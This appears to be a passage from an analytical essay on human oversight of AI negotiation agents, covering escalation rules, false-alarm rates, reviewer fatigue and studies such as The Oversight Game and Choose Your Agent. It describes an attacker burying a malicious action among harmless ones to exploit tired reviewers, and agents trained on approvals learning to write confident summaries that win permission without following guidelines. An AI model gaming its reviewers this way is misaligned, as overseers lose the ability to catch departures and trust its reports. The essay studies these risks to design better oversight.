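The default threshold is 0.7. A recruiting agent that has collected four of six required facts scores 0.67, so it has to ask another question before it can discuss pay. This makes the agent less likely to name a figure and then withdraw it when a new constraint comes up. But the score only counts answers, so a false answer raises the score as much as a true one.

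The principal also sets an authorisation boundary, which covers what the delegate may discuss and promise. A pre-execution check then handles each draft as follows:

1. If the draft contains binding language, the system rewrites it in tentative terms and marks it for approval.
2. If the draft goes beyond the delegate's authority, the system marks it for approval without changing it.
3. Otherwise, the delegate sends it.

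When the system escalates, it logs the case, notifies the principal and pauses the talks. It also escalates after two or three rounds without new information, when the tone turns hostile, or when it detects possible manipulation, such as a supplier demanding the company's client list. If the moderator's confidence in its reading of the situation is below 70%, the delegate asks the counterparty a clarifying question instead.

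In Zhao and Li's main example, a hiring manager has authorised $80,000 to $100,000 for a senior developer. The agent proposes a range of $90,000 to $100,000, and the candidate asks for $105,000. The agent then sends the manager a summary with three options: counter at $100,000 and risk losing the candidate, seek a larger budget, or keep looking, which would delay the hire by two to four weeks.

By then, the agent has already told the candidate the top of its range. Zhao and Li also suggest telling a supplier who asks for $65,000 that the approved range is $50,000 to $60,000. Both messages would violate the guidelines if the guidelines required keeping the limit private, and the check would miss them because it covers only binding language and excessive terms.

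Because accepting an offer normally creates a commitment, the first step of the check would also require a person to approve every purchase, however small. That workload may be manageable for the team in Zhao and Li's opening scenario, which runs 20 supplier negotiations in parallel, but not for a company with thousands of routine orders.

The framework is still a proposal. Zhao and Li call their evaluation plan a "conceptual blueprint". They would count violations and escalations, ask principals whether each escalation was appropriate, and run a version without the pre-execution check.

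### Other proposals and products

*AI Agents for Document Automation and Negotiation Between Buyers and Sellers* (Ismath, ICML 2025 workshop) proposes an AI broker for oil and gas trading. Software would extract prices, quantities and delivery terms from trade documents, and an agent would mediate between the two sides. Ismath hopes to shorten deals from months to days. The abstract mentions "built-in guardrails" but no handover to a person, and it reports no results. Because the broker would model both parties' constraints, it could leak one side's limit to the other.

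A patent text, *Autonomous Creation of Agreements*, claims a system that matches buyers' listings with sellers' and creates a "buyer manager AI agent" from a prompt. We can't tell from the name alone whether this agent supervises a negotiator. Pactum says its commercial agents hand difficult cases to a person, but that is only the last part of the loop of watching, messaging and escalating. A company may already run the whole loop without having published how it works.

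### When a review is worth its cost

A supervisor should call a person when the expected benefit of a review exceeds its cost:

*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*

- *p* is the probability that the departure is real.
- *L* is the loss if nobody stops it.
- *s* is the share of that loss that the reviewer would prevent.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Using invented numbers, suppose a draft contract has a 20% chance of including a promise the agent had no authority to make. The promise would cost the principal $500, a reviewer would prevent 70% of the loss on average, and a review costs $15. The expected benefit of a review is 0.2 × $500 × 0.7 = $70, which exceeds its cost, so the supervisor should call a reviewer. For the laptop buyer whose agent is about to disclose its limit, the loss is only about $35. With the same probability and reviewer, the expected benefit is $4.90, which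 is less than the cost of a review, so the supervisor should handle the problem itself.

The rule also gives the minimum probability that justifies an escalation, *c* / (*L* × *s*). In this illustration, it is about 4% for the contract and 61% for the laptop, so using a single alarm threshold for all negotiations would be wasteful.

The supervisor should usually try cheaper fixes before asking a person to review the negotiation. If a corrective message removes three-quarters of these unauthorised promises, the probability that one remains falls from 20% to 5%. The expected benefit of a review is then $17.50, barely more than its cost.

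Requests for more authority need a different calculation. When the candidate asks for $105,000, the agent can still follow its guidelines by refusing. The benefit of asking the manager instead is the probability that the manager would agree, multiplied by what the company would gain. If there is a 30% chance that the manager would agree and the hire is worth $5,000 more than continuing the search, asking is worth about $1,500.

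All of these inputs are estimates, and a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a measured probability. A company could estimate *p* better by reviewing a random sample of alerts and counting how many are right.

### How many alerts are false

Suppose a supervisor monitors 1,000 negotiations, 5% of which contain a departure. It catches 90% of the departures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other negotiations.

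| | Negotiations | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With a departure | 50 | 45 |
| Without a departure | 950 | About 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 93 |

About half the alerts are false, but that may still be acceptable. If a review again costs $15 and the reviewer prevents 70% of the loss from a real departure, reviewing alerts saves money on average when a departure costs more than about $44.

The result is much worse if the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each message. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-message negotiation is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. About 381 of the 950 harmless negotiations would then produce an alert. Only about one flagged negotiation in ten would contain a departure, and a departure would have to cost about $200 to justify the average review. A company comparing supervisors should therefore ask whether each false-alarm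 rate is per message or per negotiation.

Anyone relying on a monitor's measured precision should also check how common departures were in the test. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) measured the precision of its used-car monitor in a test where every seller was hiding a fault.

### Reviewers who tire

The share of the loss that a reviewer prevents, *s*, probably falls as the reviewer gets more requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities they need to oversee them well. Someone who approves one request after another stops reading them carefully, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Over a longer period, people who leave a task to an agent also get out of practice. A purchasing manager who no longer negotiates may fail to notice that a warranty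 clause is unusual.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation": the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases when it fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the volume of activity compounds with the number of agents, and that people can start reviewing by reflex long before anything visibly goes wrong.

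Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on reviewers' approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept. A negotiator trained this way could get better at obtaining permission but no better at following its guidelines.

This position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence comes from coding, writing and other automated work, and includes some users' own accounts. It makes a good case that fatigue is a risk, but a company can't use it to work out how many negotiations one person can review.

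*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effect with a guard that decides which of a coding agent's proposed actions to escalate to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The "best rate" in the table is the share of actions that the guard should escalate to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

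| Reviews before fatigue | Best rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to data from real reviewers of agents' actions. The guard also performed poorly on a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a negotiation supervisor would perform.

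The curve can still show why it matters how reviews are organised. Suppose one person reads all 93 alerts from the earlier example in a single session and begins to tire after 25. If the real departures are spread evenly, that person would catch about 26 of the 45. Four people sharing the alerts equally would catch all 45, because each would finish before beginning to tire.

A hostile counterparty could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In one of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeds 40% of the time if the guard escalates 88% of the harmless actions, and never if it escalates 26%. A supplier could similarly send dozens of odd but harmless requests before slipping in an expensive clause.

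### Objections and remedies

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that the user must keep in mind. This reply is strong for a coding agent that has changed 40 files, but weaker for a negotiator whose next message may be a single sentence. A long contract could be just as hard to follow, though.

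Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they note that explanations can increase unwarranted trust and that no interface makes up for a shift that is too long. They also reply that the objection that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary assumes advances nobody has demonstrated. A weaker version of that objection does apply to negotiation, where people don't need to review every price because strong models already respect stated price limits in most tests and code can catch most of the remaining breaches.

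Mitchell and colleagues list remedies including breaks, rotation between tasks, and batching related actions so the reviewer can judge them together. Planted errors may be the most useful remedy for a negotiation supervisor. The system occasionally adds a draft with a known departure to the reviewer's queue and records whether the reviewer catches it. The results give a rough measurement of *s* and show when a reviewer needs a break. The system has to keep the planted draft from reaching the other party.

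They also recommend that nobody approve actions they benefit from. For instance, a salesperson who earns commission on every closed deal shouldn't approve a seller agent's requests for larger discounts.

### Agents that learn when to ask

An agent could also reduce the reviewer's workload by learning which decisions need a person. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game with two players. At each step, the agent chooses to act or to ask, while the person chooses to trust or to oversee. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. In the main version, both players receive the same reward:

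*R* = −λ × *unsafe* − *c*<sub>ask</sub> × *ask* − *c*<sub>over</sub> × *oversee*

Each word in italics is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the penalty for an unsafe action. If a review always prevents the unsafe action, asking is worthwhile for a single step considered alone when *p*λ > *c*<sub>ask</sub> + *c*<sub>over</sub>. This is the earlier escalation rule with *s* equal to 1. In the researchers' first test, a simulated grid with patches of lava, λ is 50 and *c*<sub>ask</sub> and *c*<sub>over</sub> are each 0.1, so asking is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.4%.

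Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the agent can't gain by acting alone at the person's expense. If the two share a reward, this is true by construction. Giving a negotiator that reward is the difficult part, because an agent trained for profit may gain by doing something its principal has forbidden.

In a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the "human", on tasks that involve tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user asks the agent to place a first trade without saying what to buy or how much. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. If 5% of 1,000 steps were risky, the agent would make about 87 requests, 50 of them at risky steps. The reviewer would handle about as many requests as the 93 alerts in the earlier example, but the agent would miss almost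 none of the risky steps.

Real negotiations would probably be harder than these tasks. Overman and Bayati built the tasks with separate safe and risky steps, and a risky step always became safe if the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw it. Each review carried a fixed penalty, and the simulated human never got tired. The researchers say that tests with real people are still needed.

The person in this game also can't override an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily, but it would be dangerous in a negotiation. An agent that accepts a supplier's false claim about who has approved a price has no reason to ask. The supervisor should therefore be able to call a person even when the negotiator doesn't ask for one.

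Requests should not become too rare. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who seldom need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing. A reviewer who sees one case a month may be rested but unprepared, so planted cases could help here too.

### Approving every move

A principal could avoid the question of when to escalate by approving every move, or none. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared such arrangements with 243 people in 81 groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

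- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could skip the help on any turn. The right-hand column below shows how much more of the maximum possible gain groups with AI help achieved than groups without it, which achieved 53.7% of the maximum.

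| Type of help | Players who preferred it | Change in group gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI help. According to the paper's abstract, groups gained significantly only with the delegate, but the *p*-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 when corrected for testing three kinds of help. In addition, the groups without AI came from an earlier study. The advantage of full delegation is therefore plausible but unproven.

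The researchers' explanation is that people weaken the AI's proposals. Players who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. But accepted trades that began with AI help were worth nearly the same in both conditions, 3.20 with the advisor and 3.29 with the delegate. The larger difference was in trades that players proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. The researchers acknowledge that good offers from delegates may have improved the whole market, or that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate.

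Time pressure also put reviewing at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took about ten of those seconds to respond. A manager with an hour to consider a supplier's offer might make better changes.

The game had no guidelines for an agent to break, so it can't show how many violations a reviewer would catch. It does suggest that many people want the final say even when having it may not improve the result. The researchers propose a compromise in which the system displays each draft and sends it unless the person objects within a set time. This could work for a routine counteroffer within the agent's limits. But a person in a meeting would approve everything by default, so a message that exceeds those limits should need explicit approval.

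### What the reviewer needs to see

In the GAIA framework, the reviewer receives the stage of the talks, the last three messages, the known and missing facts, the limit at stake, any safety warnings, and options with their advantages and drawbacks. This is a sensible minimum, but in the hiring example, the manager's summary leaves out the candidate's own words. A manager who sees only this summary has to rely on the agent's account, as Seymour did in the shop.

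For the laptop, suppose the seller is holding at $610 and the buyer's maximum is $600. A useful request to the buyer might contain the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | May the agent pay $610? |
| Guideline | "Never pay more than $600" |
| Seller's exact words | "$610 is final. Someone else is coming at five." |
| What nobody has verified | Whether another buyer exists |
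| Earlier offers | Buyer: $540, $560, $590. Seller: $650, $620, $610 |
| Deadline and default | Reply by 4 p.m., or the agent keeps its offer at $590 |

A recommendation can help a busy reviewer, but it can also influence the decision too much. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. The hiring manager could write down the highest salary worth paying and then read the agent's three options. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for expensive decisions.

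Reviewers also need examples of how to apply soft guidelines. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The labels agreed only moderately across the three roles, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Human reviewers may agree more or less, but two managers could easily disagree about whether "this is the best we can do" is misleading.

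If reviewers keep approving the same kind of exception, the principal should probably change the guideline. The principal should do this by explicitly editing the settings, so that the supervisor doesn't gradually become more lenient, as Seymour did.

### While the other party waits

Zhao and Li's escalation procedure pauses the talks but doesn't specify a holding message or a deadline for the principal. Their formal design lists escalation as a final state, but in their hiring example the talks resume once the manager has decided. They leave the rules for timeouts and resuming to a later extension.

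*c* should include the cost of waiting. If the deal would be worth $40 to the buyer and there is a 10% chance that the laptop seller finds someone else within an hour, an hour's delay costs the buyer $4 on average. None of these studies measures how counterparties react to such a delay.

A pause can also reveal the buyer's limit. If the buyer's agent answers within seconds except when a price is above its maximum, the seller can find that maximum by testing which prices cause a delay. A message such as "I need permission to go above $600" reveals it outright. "I'll reply by 4 p.m." is safer, especially if the agent also delays its replies to some offers within its limit. The message should come from an approved template so that it doesn't need its own review, and it has to be true. An agent that blames an absent manager when nobody is reviewing the offer would break a guideline not to mislead.

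The other party may also still be able to accept an earlier offer during the pause. If the buyer's agent has offered $590 and the buyer is now considering whether to buy the laptop at all, the seller could accept before the buyer decides. The agent should put an expiry time on each offer, or withdraw the offer when the review begins if the guidelines and the platform's rules allow it.

If the person doesn't answer in time, the agent should make no new commitment. It can keep its last valid offer open or end the talks politely. If this happens often, the principal could appoint a second reviewer or give the agent more authority over small amounts, such as an extra $10 on a $600 laptop.
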